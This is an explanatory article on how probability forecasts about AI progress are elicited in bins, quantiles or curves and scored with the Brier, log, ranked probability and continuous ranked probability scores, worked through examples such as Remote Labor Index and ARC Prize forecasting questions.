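# Bins, quantiles and continuous curves: eliciting and scoring probability forecasts about AI

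## Asking for and scoring a probability distribution

A probability forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes instead of giving a single best guess. Epidemiologists make such forecasts about flu seasons and economists about inflation, and a growing number of surveys and prediction platforms now collect them about AI. When the subject is a quantity or a date, such as a benchmark score in 2030 or the year a milestone arrives, the forecast is a probability distribution, which divides 100% of the probability among all the possible values. Asking people for their distributions is called elicitation. Judging a distribution afterwards requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the actual result into a number.

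The example in this section is a question that forecasters worked on during 2026: what is the best score any AI system will have reached on the Remote Labor Index by 31 December 2026? The index is a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Its score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported a top rate of 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. The leaderboard of Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center, now lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 first, at 21.25%.

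The question comes from a yearly survey that the AI Futures Project announced with AI Digest in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31* copied it. The market's rules show how much a question must specify before anyone can give it a probability. Only official releases count. The AI's computing power may not cost more than a human's wages for the same work. A named judge may choose to count a model released in 2026 but evaluated after New Year.

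### One belief, three formats

Ruth, an imaginary forecaster, answers in early 2026, when the best published rate is still in the low single digits. She expects fast progress but is quite unsure how fast.

Suppose Ruth's form has five ordered bins, which are answer ranges that have a natural order and together cover every possible outcome. She assigns a 10% probability to a score below 10%, 25% to a score of 10–20%, 30% to 20–30%, 25% to 30–50%, and 10% to 50% or more. The bin edges are the values where one bin ends and the next begins, here 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. A careful questioner also states which bin includes each edge. On Manifold, for example, a score of exactly 20.0% belongs to the 20–30% bin. Ruth's outermost bins have natural limits because an automation rate must be between 0 and 100%. A question about revenue or dates has no such limit on at least one side, so its last bin is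 open-ended, such as "after 2050".

A different form might ask her for quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, and the 50% quantile is the median. Ruth gives scores of 10%, 17%, 24%, 36% and 50% for the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. She thinks the best score is equally likely to end up above or below 24%, and has a one in ten chance of passing 50%.

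On a third form she draws a curve that rises quickly to a peak just above 20%, then falls slowly to the right, with a long, thin tail over the high scores.

Ruth's bins and quantiles express the same belief, as the cumulative distribution (CDF) shows. For each value, the CDF gives the probability that the outcome is at or below it. (If a score can fall exactly on an edge, whether "at" counts depends on the edge rule. With a smooth curve it makes no difference.) Adding up Ruth's bins from the left gives a CDF of 10%, 35%, 65% and 90% at successive bin edges. Her quantiles are other points on the same curve.

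| Score | Probability at or below it | Format that records the point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | bins and quantiles |
| 17 | 25% | quantiles |
| 20 | 35% | bins |
| 24 | 50% | quantiles |
| 30 | 65% | bins |
| 36 | 75% | quantiles |
| 50 | 90% | bins and quantiles |

In fixed-bin elicitation, the questioner picks score ranges and the forecaster gives a probability for each. In quantile elicitation, the questioner picks the probabilities and the forecaster gives the matching scores. The drawn curve gives a probability for every score, including those that neither form asks about. In a real example of fixed bins, Manifold's version had nine, and in early 2026 its traders put 6% on a score below 10%, 20% on the next bin and 24% on the one after that, so about half of the market's probability lay below 30%.

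The analyst has to decide how probability is spread between the recorded points. An analyst who had only Ruth's bins and drew straight lines between the edges would put her median at 25 and her 75% quantile at 38, where she would have said 24 and 36. The error is small because her bins are narrow where she has most of her probability. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) uses the same straight-line method to find quartiles from a quarterly inflation survey, whose form until late 2024 had twelve bins of half a percentage point between −1% and 5% and an open-ended bin at each end. It warns that when a respondent puts a lot of probability in the top bin, the analyst has to assume where in that bin the probability lies. Any measure of the respondent's uncertainty then depends on that assumption.

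Finer bins reduce the problem. *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) describes a US Centers for Disease Control flu forecasting contest in which a single forecast could have 131 bins between 0% and 13%. A computer model can fill in that many bins, but a person answering a survey is unlikely to do so carefully.

Quantiles leave gaps too, and analysts usually fill them by fitting a curve. The choice of curve matters because some curves cannot match every answer a respondent gives. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, collected three data points from each respondent and sought a distribution that matched all three. Earlier studies had used the Gamma distribution, a standard lopsided bell shape. It has only two adjustable parameters, which generally aren't enough to match three points, so the fitted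 curves in those studies departed from people's answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* had pre-registered a plan to use the Gamma, but dropped it and tried a series of more flexible shapes in turn.

### Rewarding honest reports

If forecasters are scored by the probability they gave to what happened, they can raise their average score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, shows this with the question of whether a fair die will come up six. The true probability is one in six, about 17%. A forecaster who says 17% scores 0.83 when the die shows another number, which happens five times out of six, and 0.17 when it shows six, for an average of 0.72. Saying 5% raises the average to 0.80, and saying 0% raises it to 0.83.

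A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. On the same die, reporting the true belief of 17% gives an average log score of −0.45, compared with −0.54 for reporting 5% and about −0.50 for reporting 30%.

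The other classic rule, the Brier score, is a penalty, so lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rule is proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The term (p − q)² is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q.

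The algebra also shows that the Brier score gives the same expected penalty for forecasting too high as for forecasting too low by the same amount. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2026), the guide to a widely used software package for grading forecasts, simulates a million events with a true probability of 70%. Compared with forecasting 70%, forecasting 85% or 55% added 0.022 or 0.023 to the average Brier penalty. Under the log score, the overconfident 85% forecast added 0.072, while the underconfident 55% forecast added only 0.047.

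Propriety guarantees that the true distribution scores best on average, but it does not determine how two wrong forecasts rank, so it does not single out one correct rule. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) notes that different proper rules will often rank two imperfect forecasts differently, and it is easy to construct an example with Ruth's five bins.

### Five bins as plain categories

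With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between each category's probability and its result. The result is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. In this original 1950 form, the score ranges from 0 to 2, according to the scoring rules page on the discussion site LessWrong. The log score needs no adaptation, since it uses only the probability of the category that occurred.

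If Opus 5.5's 21.25% is still the best score at the end of the year, the outcome falls in the 20–30% bin, which Ruth gave a 30% probability. Her Brier score is 0.01 + 0.0625 + 0.49 + 0.0625 + 0.01 = 0.635. Her log score is the natural logarithm of 0.3, or −1.20.

Suppose one forecaster gives the right bin 30% and each of the other four 17.5%, while another gives the right bin 32% and puts the remaining 68% in a single wrong bin. The second forecaster gets a slightly better log score, −1.14 against −1.20, but a much worse Brier score, 0.92 against 0.61. The Brier score squares the error in each bin, so 68% on one wrong bin adds far more than 17.5% on each of four. Statisticians call the log score "local" because it depends only on the probability given to the true outcome.

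The two rules also treat extreme confidence differently. The worst possible Brier score is 2, but a log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gave 0% to the bin that occurred gets minus infinity. Metaculus gives the example of a yes-or-no question on which moving from 99% to 99.9% on "yes" raises the log score by 0.009 if the answer is yes and lowers it by 2.3 if it is no. The platform therefore limits forecasts on such questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

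For a benchmark question, the more serious problem with both rules is that they ignore how far the misplaced probability is from the outcome. Suppose Paul and Joan each gave 30% to the 20–30% bin. Paul put his other 70% on the next bin up, 30–50%, while Joan put hers on a score of 50% or more. If the outcome was 21.25%, Paul's 70% was one bin too high and Joan's was two bins too high. Anyone who had planned the year around Joan's forecast would have prepared for AI systems that complete at least half of all freelance projects to a professional standard. Yet both forecasts receive a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of −1.20.

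Neither formula uses the order of the bins. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) points out that if you shuffle the categories, moving the forecast probabilities and the result together, neither score changes. This property suits a question about which company will have the top model in December, where no wrong company is nearer to the truth than another.

Bins on a number line can be nearer to or farther from the outcome, and the CDF allows a precise definition of a forecast's distance. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) gives the definition that Staël von Holstein proposed in 1970. One forecast is more distant from the outcome than another if its cumulative probability is at least as high at every edge below the outcome and no higher at every edge above it, and the two differ at one or more edges. Paul's and Joan's forecasts agree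 at every edge except 50%, which is above the outcome. Joan's is more distant because her cumulative probability there is 30%, while Paul's is 100%. A rule that always gives the more distant forecast a worse score is "sensitive to distance". The best known of these rules is the ranked probability score, which works on cumulative probabilities.

Not everyone wants that sensitivity. Bosse notes that many people regard locality as a virtue. One argument for it is that a forecaster should be judged only on the probability given to what happened, because the rest of the forecast concerns things that did not happen. I find this persuasive for unordered categories but much less so for a benchmark score, where the bins divide a single quantity at points the questioner chose. If the best score had been 1.3 points lower, it would have landed in a different bin, and Paul, Joan and Ruth would all have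 had different grades for almost the same result.

### Asking and grading

Elicitation covers everything that shapes the answer before the result is known: the wording, the range offered, the bins or quantiles, and any reference figures printed beside the question. Scoring starts when the result arrives. A survey could use Manifold's nine bins unchanged, and its organisers could then grade the answers with the Brier score, the log score or another rule.

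The scoring rule still has to match the question, even when the forecast is a single number. Bosse simulated 1,000 values from a lopsided distribution and compared a forecaster who always reported their mean with one who reported figures about 10 lower. The forecaster who reported the mean had the lower squared error (2,171 against 2,290) but the higher absolute error (34.5 against 32.5), because absolute error rewards reporting the median, which differs from the mean in lopsided data. If the question asks for "your best guess" without specifying the mean or the median, the forecaster has to guess how the answer will be scored.

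A scoring rule can also motivate people to think carefully about their forecasts. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) takes into account that working out one's own quantiles is hard, and that an expert with nothing at stake may not bother. But the incentive depends on the whole reward, including how the organisers use the scores. Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, and describes this as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. With only a few questions, squaring makes it more attractive to gamble on extreme answers.

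None of this addresses how the format of a question influences the forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the previous year's edition of the AI Digest survey, which had 421 respondents. One question asked for the best score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks with a theoretical maximum of about 1.82. Some people forecast a higher score, apparently without having considered that there was a ceiling, which bins ending at 1.82 would have shown them.

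Another question asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on an outdated number for OpenAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI concludes that the low starting figure (an anchoring effect) explains only part of the miss, because tripling a corrected base of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below the result. Respondents who multiplied up from $4.7 billion were reporting what they believed, so a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reporting, would not have corrected their error.

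Bin layout can have the same kind of effect, and *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) notes that this has called the bin format of inflation surveys into question. Suppose the questioner replaces Ruth's top bin, "50% or more", with the four bins that Manifold used (50–60%, 60–70%, 70–80%, and 80% or more). Ruth finds none of them impossible and writes down 5%, 4%, 3% and 2%. These add up to 14%, but she had given the single bin 10%. She was honest both times, and a proper rule gives her an incentive to write 10% on one form and 14% on the other.

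## Good Judgment's ordered-category questions and the ranked probability score

Good Judgment Open is a public website where anyone can forecast world events and compete for accuracy. Its parent company grew out of the Good Judgment Project, which won ACE, a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. When a question asks about a quantity, the site offers ordered bins and scores forecasts with its ordered categorical scoring rule, which gives partial credit for probability placed in bins near the correct one.

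### One Brier score for each edge

The rule turns a question with several bins into a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, suppose a question about a benchmark score has the bins 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 and 80–100, and the result falls in the 40–60 bin. Forecast A puts 5%, 15%, 40%, 30% and 10% on the bins, in that order, and forecast B puts 30%, 5%, 40%, 10% and 15% on them. Both put 40% on the correct bin, so both have a log score of −0.92. Their other four probabilities are the same numbers in a different order, so both also have a Brier score of 0.485.

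Good Judgment Open first splits the scale into two groups, below 20 and everything else. A gave these groups 5% and 95%. The result was in the upper group, so A's Brier score for this split is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The site repeats this at 40, 60 and 80 and averages the four scores. A's average is 0.106, which beats B's 0.149 because lower scores are better.

The ranked probability score (RPS) does nearly the same thing with cumulative probabilities. For a question with n bins, let F be the forecast's cumulative probability at an edge, and let O be 0 if the outcome is above that edge and 1 if it is below. Then

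RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (Fₙ₋₁ − Oₙ₋₁)²

| Edge | O | A's cumulative probability | A's squared gap | B's cumulative probability | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.0900 |
| 40 | 0 | 20% | 0.0400 | 35% | 0.1225 |
| 60 | 1 | 60% | 0.1600 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| 80 | 1 | 90% | 0.0100 | 85% | 0.0225 |
| Sum | | | 0.2125 | | 0.2975 |

Many authors divide the sum by the number of edges, which gives 0.053 for A and 0.074 for B. Good Judgment Open's figures are double these because it counts the error in both groups of each cut, and the two errors are always equal. The three versions rank forecasters identically on any one question.

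The ranked probability score comes from weather forecasting. *Scoring in Context*, by the philosopher Douven, recounts that Epstein proposed it in 1969 for forecasts of ranked categories and that Murphy proved in the same year that it is strictly proper. It is strictly proper because the Brier score is. Each edge between bins defines a yes-or-no question, and forecasters get the best expected penalty on it only by reporting their honest cumulative probability. The cumulative probabilities then determine the probability of each bin.

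The RPS also separates Paul and Joan, who tied on both the Brier and log scores on the Remote Labor Index question. Paul put 70% one bin too high and gets an RPS of 0.49, while Joan put it two bins too high and gets 0.98.

### Merging bins

Suppose the questioner had merged the top two bins of the five-bin example into a single bin, 60–100, removing the edge at 80. Forecaster A's beliefs are unchanged, but her sum is now 0.2025 over three edges, and her average per edge rises from 0.053 to 0.068 because she had done well at the removed edge. B's average also rises, from 0.074 to 0.092, so A still has the better score.

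Merging the bottom two bins instead, which removes the edge at 20, reverses the ranking. A's squared gaps now add up to 0.2100 and B's to 0.2075, so B scores slightly better. Most of B's penalty came from the 30% it gave to the lowest bin, and the new form does not record whether that 30% was below 20 or between 20 and 40.

The ranking of A and B can reverse because neither forecast is more distant from the outcome in Staël von Holstein's sense. B's cumulative probabilities are worse than A's at 20, 40 and 80 but better at 60, so the ranking depends on which edges the questioner includes. Joan's forecast, by contrast, is at least as far off as Paul's at every edge, so merging bins could make them tie but could never put Joan ahead.

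Adding a bin that a forecaster considers impossible can also change the average. In Douven's example, a forecaster called David gives a student a 10% chance of an A on an exam, 50% of a B and 40% of a C. The student gets a C, and David's average per edge is 0.185. Douven then adds a grade of C− with zero probability and reports that the score rises to 0.243. That would be correct if the new grade were between B and C, such as a C+. But a C− is below a C, so it adds an edge with no error, and David's average falls to 0.123.

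The number of bins affects scores even when forecasters use all of them. *Fair Skill Brier Score*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that comparing experts' Brier scores across events with different numbers of outcomes is unfair, since events with more outcomes are usually harder to forecast. Under the ordered rule, more bins can lower the score. If every bin is equally likely and the forecaster knows this, going from five bins to eight raises the expected Brier score from 0.80 to 0.875 but slightly lowers the average RPS per edge, from 0.20 to 0.19.

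### AI questions in ordered bins

Two of Good Judgment Open's resolved AI questions show how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. Both asked how accurate the first prize winner would be in the ARC Prize, a yearly competition on a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024) had five bins. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) had eight bins and used a new version of the benchmark, on which AI systems had scored much lower.

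| 2024 bins | Final crowd forecast | 2025 bins | Final crowd forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 40% | 0% | below 10% | 1% |
| **40–55% (result)** | 2% | 10–15% | 1% |
| 55–70% | 94% | 15–20% | 13% |
| 70–85% | 3% | **20–30% (result)** | 54% |
| 85% or higher | 1% | 30–45% | 28% |
| | | 45–65% | 1% |
| | | 65–85% | 2% |
| | | 85% or higher | 1% |

In 2024 the crowd was almost certain and missed by one bin. If the bins are treated as plain categories, its final forecast has a Brier score of 1.85, close to the worst possible score of 2. Under the ordered rule it scores 0.48, because the forecast was badly wrong at only one bin edge, 55%. If the winner had scored below 40%, a miss of two bins, the Brier score would have risen only to 1.89, but the ordered score would have roughly doubled to 0.98. Even with partial credit, the crowd did worse than someone who had put 20% on each bin, who would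 have scored 0.30 under the ordered rule.

The 2025 forecast was much better. Its ordered score is about 0.04, compared with 0.20 for an even spread over the eight bins. It came from a small crowd of 17 forecasters, against 45 the year before. (These calculations use the final forecasts. The site scores each day's forecast and averages over the life of the question.)

The 2025 bins range from 5 to 20 percentage points in width, but each edge counts equally. Probability placed on 10–15% and probability placed on 45–65% are both two edges away from the winning bin, although the second is much farther away in percentage points. Equal weighting may suit a benchmark on which scores tend to multiply, since half the true score and double the true score are then about equally wrong. A questioner who prefers to score by distance in percentage points can weight each edge by the distance it represents.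 The rule remains proper with any fixed positive weights, because forecasters still get their best expected score at every edge by reporting their true probabilities. With these distance weights, the sum approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as the bins become narrower.

A wide bin at the end of the scale hides all differences between the results that fall in it. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is about Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, on which the best score in early February was 38.3%. The seven bins begin with "less than 40%" and end with "75% or more". Soon after the question opened, the crowd put 34% on 50–55%, 45% on 55–65%, 21% on 65–75% and nothing on the other bins. That forecast would have an average RPS of 0.29 per edge and a log score of minus infinity whether the result were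 76% or 98%.

CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology launched in 2020, asked many AI questions with five bins, the lowest and highest open-ended. One was about the number of AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in the second half of 2021. The crowd gave 6% to fewer than 26,000 papers, 12% to 26,000–28,000, 26% to 28,000–30,000, 35% to 30,000–32,000 and 22% to more than 32,000. Another was about the Pentagon's spending on AI research contracts in the same months. The crowd gave 5% to less than $200 million, 23% to $200–350 million, 34% to $350–500 million, 23% to $500–650 million and 15% to more than $650 million.

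Foretell's staff published results for earlier rounds of these questions as single figures. For papers in the third quarter of 2020, the crowd's mean was 10,793 and the actual number was 10,808. For Pentagon contracts in the second half of 2020, the mean was $441 million and the actual total was $302.8 million, which Foretell called its crowd's biggest miss to date. With the 2021 bin edges, those two amounts fall in neighbouring bins.

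*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how the Center used these single figures to judge which of three scenarios for 2025 was becoming more likely, by comparing the crowd's forecast of each metric with a projection from past data. The crowd's forecast for Pentagon AI contracts was above trend. As with the inflation survey, though, a mean taken from bins depends on the value the analyst chooses for the open-ended bin. In the 2021 contracts question, using the midpoint of every closed bin gives a mean of about $451 million if the top bin is set at $725 million, and about $491 million if it is set at $1 billion. The RPS avoids this choice because it uses only the probabilities at the bin edges.

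Foretell later moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, then became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND has since closed the site and left a read-only archive with 298 scored questions.

### The dispute over near misses

Douven argues for distance-sensitive scoring by comparing three forecasts in two settings. David gives 10%, 50% and 40% to outcomes A, B and C, Emma gives 50%, 10% and 40%, and Frank gives 30%, 30% and 40%. C turns out to be true. If the outcomes are candidates for president of a university, there is no reason to prefer David's forecast to Emma's. If they are exam grades, David's looks better, because he put most of his misplaced probability on the grade next to the true one. The log score gives all three forecasts the same score in both settings. The Brier score ties David and Emma and puts Frank ahead, because it favours an even spread over the wrong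 answers. The average RPS, where lower is better, is 0.185 for David, 0.225 for Frank and 0.305 for Emma, which matches most people's judgment about the grades.

Advocates of the log score reply that only the probability given to the actual outcome should count, and McCarthy showed in 1956 that no other strictly proper rule is local in this sense. Bickel also objects that under the Brier score, a forecaster can put more probability on the truth than a rival and still score worse. The same can happen under the RPS. On the 2025 ARC Prize question, a forecaster with 60% on the winning bin and 40% on "85% or higher" would have an RPS of 0.64, which is worse than the crowd's score of about 0.13, even though the crowd put only 54% on the winning bin.

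Which of these two forecasts should score better depends on what the forecast is for. If the aim is to test whether a forecaster can pick the bin, 60% beats 54%. But people usually ask about a quantity because they want to know its rough size, in this case how capable the winning system will be, and the crowd's forecast was far more useful for that.

One advantage of the log score is that merging bins that do not contain the outcome leaves it unchanged, whereas merging reversed the RPS ranking of A and B. But the log score depends heavily on the width of the bin that contains the outcome. If the 2025 form had split the 20–30% bin in two, and the crowd had divided its 54% evenly between the halves, its log score would have dropped from −0.62 to −1.31 with no change in what it believed.

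Weighting each bin's squared error by its distance from the true bin would be a simpler way to account for distance, but Douven proves that no rule of this kind is proper. Under one such rule, David would get his best expected score by reporting 14.6%, 54.8% and 30.6% instead of his real beliefs. If he adopted those numbers as his beliefs and kept repeating the process, he would eventually arrive at 8.3%, 83.3% and 8.3%, and so would Emma and Frank, whatever they believed at the start. The RPS avoids this problem because its weights do not depend on which outcome occurs.

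Douven concludes that no single rule suits every question, and that the RPS is best avoided where the answers have no natural order. The answers had no natural order in Good Judgment Open's sister question for the 2025 competition, *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025). They were listed alphabetically from Anthropic to xAI, followed by "Another organization", which was the right answer and had been given 28% by the crowd. An ordered rule would have penalized a forecast for xAI much less than one for Anthropic, because xAI was closer to the right answer on the list.

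### Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination

An average score does not show why a forecaster did well. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score separates calibration, which is whether events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time, from discrimination, which is whether the forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. The standard version requires every question to have the same unordered answers and every forecast to count equally, and forecasting tournaments break all of these conditions.

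Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, extend the decomposition to ordered questions by treating each cut as a separate, weighted yes-or-no forecast. In ACE, where teams updated their forecasts daily, one cut on one day of a five-bin question open for 100 days gets a weight of 1/(number of questions × 100 days × 4 cuts). An ordered question therefore counts as much as any other, however many bins it has. To give all questions the same number of answers, Merkle and Hartman add dummy answers with zero probability, which don't affect the score. They then shuffle the answer labels many times and average the results, because "answer A" means something different on every question.

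The test used four forecasting systems from ACE and 76 questions, 21% of them ordered. The weighted Brier score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination, and uncertainty is the same for all four systems.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.607 | 0.597 | 0.573 | 0.553 |
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
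| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.353 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.349 |

System 1 was the best at discriminating between what would and would not happen, but it came last overall because its probabilities were the least well calibrated. System 2 came first without being the best at either discrimination or calibration. Merkle and Hartman pool ordered and unordered questions in these figures, so they don't show whether any system was especially good at placing probability near the right bin.

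### When a question can close early

Averaging scores over time creates a different problem, which affects even yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment Open and Foretell both ran on software from Cultivate Labs. The software averages a forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplies the result by the participation rate, which is the fraction of the question's duration when the forecaster had an active forecast. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the combined score is not proper, although the Brier score is.

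The fault is that the software scores a question only over the time it was open. If a question planned for a year closes after two weeks because the event has happened, those two weeks make up the entire score, but if the event doesn't happen, they make up only 2/52 of it. Early forecasts therefore count far more when the answer is yes.

Sempere and Lawsen's example is a question with a 10% chance of closing with a yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of running for a year and closing with a no. The forecaster reports p for the first two weeks, then 0% once the danger has passed. Using the one-sided Brier score, the expected penalty is

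0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The expected penalty is lowest, at 0.026, when p is about 74%. The honest answer, 10%, has an expected penalty of 0.081, about three times as high. Subtracting the crowd's score, as the sites do for their leaderboards, doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, because the forecaster has no control over that score.

The shorter the early period relative to the whole question, the greater the exaggeration. Sempere and Lawsen say that a forecaster who sees a 1% chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question should report 99.86%. Their calculation enters the 1% as 1 instead of 0.01. Their general formula gives about 88%, which is still far above 1%.

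Sempere and Lawsen also show a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date. The crowd's probability was high at first and then fell, as we would expect if the faulty incentive were affecting forecasts. One example is not enough to establish the cause, and they do not think the forecasters were deliberately gaming the score.

The ordered scoring rule is an average of yes-or-no scores, so it too can reward exaggerated forecasts, but only on questions that can close early. The ARC Prize questions closed when the competitions ended, so their forecasters had little to gain from exaggerating. Forecasters have much more to gain from it on a question that closes as soon as some system passes a milestone.

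The remedy is to divide by the question's planned length even when it closes early. In the example, the two weeks then count for 2/52 of the score whatever happens, and the best report is 10%. Metaculus already scores this way, and Sempere and Lawsen say it confuses new users because questions that close early are worth less.

When Sempere and Lawsen contacted Good Judgment, the company said it already knew about the problem and had pointed it out to IARPA during ACE, but other participants had voted against correcting it. The company also said that the private platform used by its Superforecasters, its selected top performers, has a proper scoring rule. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments*, had separately urged Cultivate Labs to change how its score handles the timing of forecasts.

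Good Judgment Open does not appear to have announced a correction to its public site. For Foretell's successor, RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes the Brier and relative Brier scores and explains that only the last forecast of each day counts and that forecasters can quit a question. It mentions no change to the time weighting. That platform has now closed, and its leaderboards are preserved as they stood.

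## Metaculus's continuous questions about AI benchmarks

Forecasters answer Metaculus's continuous questions by drawing a curve rather than filling in bins. The question writer sets a range, such as 0 to 100 for a benchmark score, and each forecaster draws the curve higher where a result seems more likely. The writer also makes each end of the range either closed, meaning that no result can lie beyond it, or open. If an end is open, the forecaster gives some probability to results beyond the range, and that probability and the area under the curve add up to 100%.

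Suppose Metaculus had asked Ruth's question, about the best Remote Labor Index score of 2026, with a range of 0 to 50 and an open upper end. She gave a 10% probability to a score of 50 or more, so her curve would hold 90% of the probability and the other 10% would lie above the range.

The software divides the range into 200 equal steps and stores the forecast as a CDF. On Ruth's question, each step would be a quarter of a point. In effect, she fills in 200 narrow bins by shaping a curve instead of typing 200 numbers.

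### Scoring by the height of the curve

Under a smooth curve, any exact score, such as 21.25%, has zero probability, so the ordinary log score would not work. Metaculus instead takes the natural logarithm of the probability density at the outcome. Density is probability per unit of the scale, and here the unit is the whole range, so a flat curve has a density of 1 everywhere and a log score of 0. If Ruth spreads her 30% for the 20–30 bin evenly, she has 3% on each percentage point. The range is 50 points wide, so her density there is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5. If the result is 21.25%, her log score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

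Unlike the log of a probability, this score can be positive. Without limits on the curve, a very thin spike could score arbitrarily high in the right place and arbitrarily low in the wrong one. Metaculus therefore adds a flat layer with a density of 0.01 to every forecast, so no result inside the range can score worse than ln 0.01 = −4.61. It also caps the density at about 35, which keeps the score below about 3.56. A density of 35 puts roughly 17.5% of the probability in a single step, so even a forecaster who is certain of the result has to spread the forecast over at least six steps.

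Metaculus does not collect a curve beyond an open end. If the result lands there, it scores the forecast like an answer to the yes-or-no question of whether the result will be above the range. Ruth, who put 10% above the range, would get ln 0.10 = −2.30 whether the best score was 55% or 95%. This is tail truncation, the loss of information about extreme outcomes that fall outside the question's range. Two forecasters could submit identical forecasts even if one expected a score just past 50% and the other expected nearly complete automation. The top automation rate on this benchmark has climbed so fast that a range that looked generous when the question opened could turn out to be too short.

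Some quantities come only in whole numbers, such as how many of the six problems at a mathematical olympiad a model solves. Metaculus used to put such questions on the continuous scale. In *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API*, the user jkraybill asked about a question whose possible answers ran from 1 to 16. Because the lower end was closed, the stored CDF had to be zero at 1, as though 1 were impossible. Sylvain Chevalier, a Metaculus developer, explained that the score depended on the height of the density curve at 1, which could still be above zero.

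jkraybill then worked out the best way to forecast three equally likely outcomes, 0, 1 and 2. The forecaster should put a third of the probability in the first step, a third in the step just above the middle and a third in the last, with the permitted minimum everywhere else. Chevalier agreed. Anyone who drew a smooth hump gave most of the probability to impossible values such as 0.7, so the score partly rewarded knowing how the software stored the curve. Under the current rule, Metaculus scores these questions by the probability of the outcome itself. The floor is now 0.01 divided by the number of possible outcomes in the range. For the olympiad question, with seven possible answers, that comes to about 0.14% each.

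### From bins to a continuous score

The log score depends on the curve's height at one value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole curve, and it grows out of the ranked probability score (RPS) that Good Judgment's rule resembles. Take a flat forecast over 0 to 100 and a result of 21.25. With five equal bins, the squared gaps at the edges 20, 40, 60 and 80 are 0.04, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. Their sum is 0.60, and multiplying by the bin width of 20 points gives 12.0. The same calculation gives 14.5 with ten bins, 15.9 with twenty and 16.6 with 200. After that, finer bins hardly change it. The limit is the integral

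CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx

where F and O have the same meaning as in the RPS, but at every value x instead of only at the bin edges. The score comes in the units of the question, here percentage points. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one value, the CRPS is simply the distance between that value and the result.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, solve the integral for box-shaped forecasts, which spread the probability evenly between a low value L and a high value H. If the outcome y lies inside the box, the score is

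((y − L)³ + (H − y)³) / (3(H − L)²)

If y lies below the box, the CRPS is (L − y) + (H − L)/3. These formulas make it easy to find forecasts on which the CRPS and the log score disagree. The table shows the scores for three boxes on a range of 0 to 100 when the result is 21.25.

| Forecast | CRPS (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 22 to 32 | 4.1 | −4.61 |
| Wide: 0 to 60 | 6.3 | 0.51 |
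| Narrow, moved down one point: 21 to 31 | 3.1 | 2.30 |

The narrow forecast has a better CRPS than the wide one because all its probability was within 11 points of the result. But it gets the lowest log score that Metaculus allows, because the result fell outside its range. Moving the narrow forecast down by one point changes its log score from the worst in the table to the best, but improves its CRPS by only one point.

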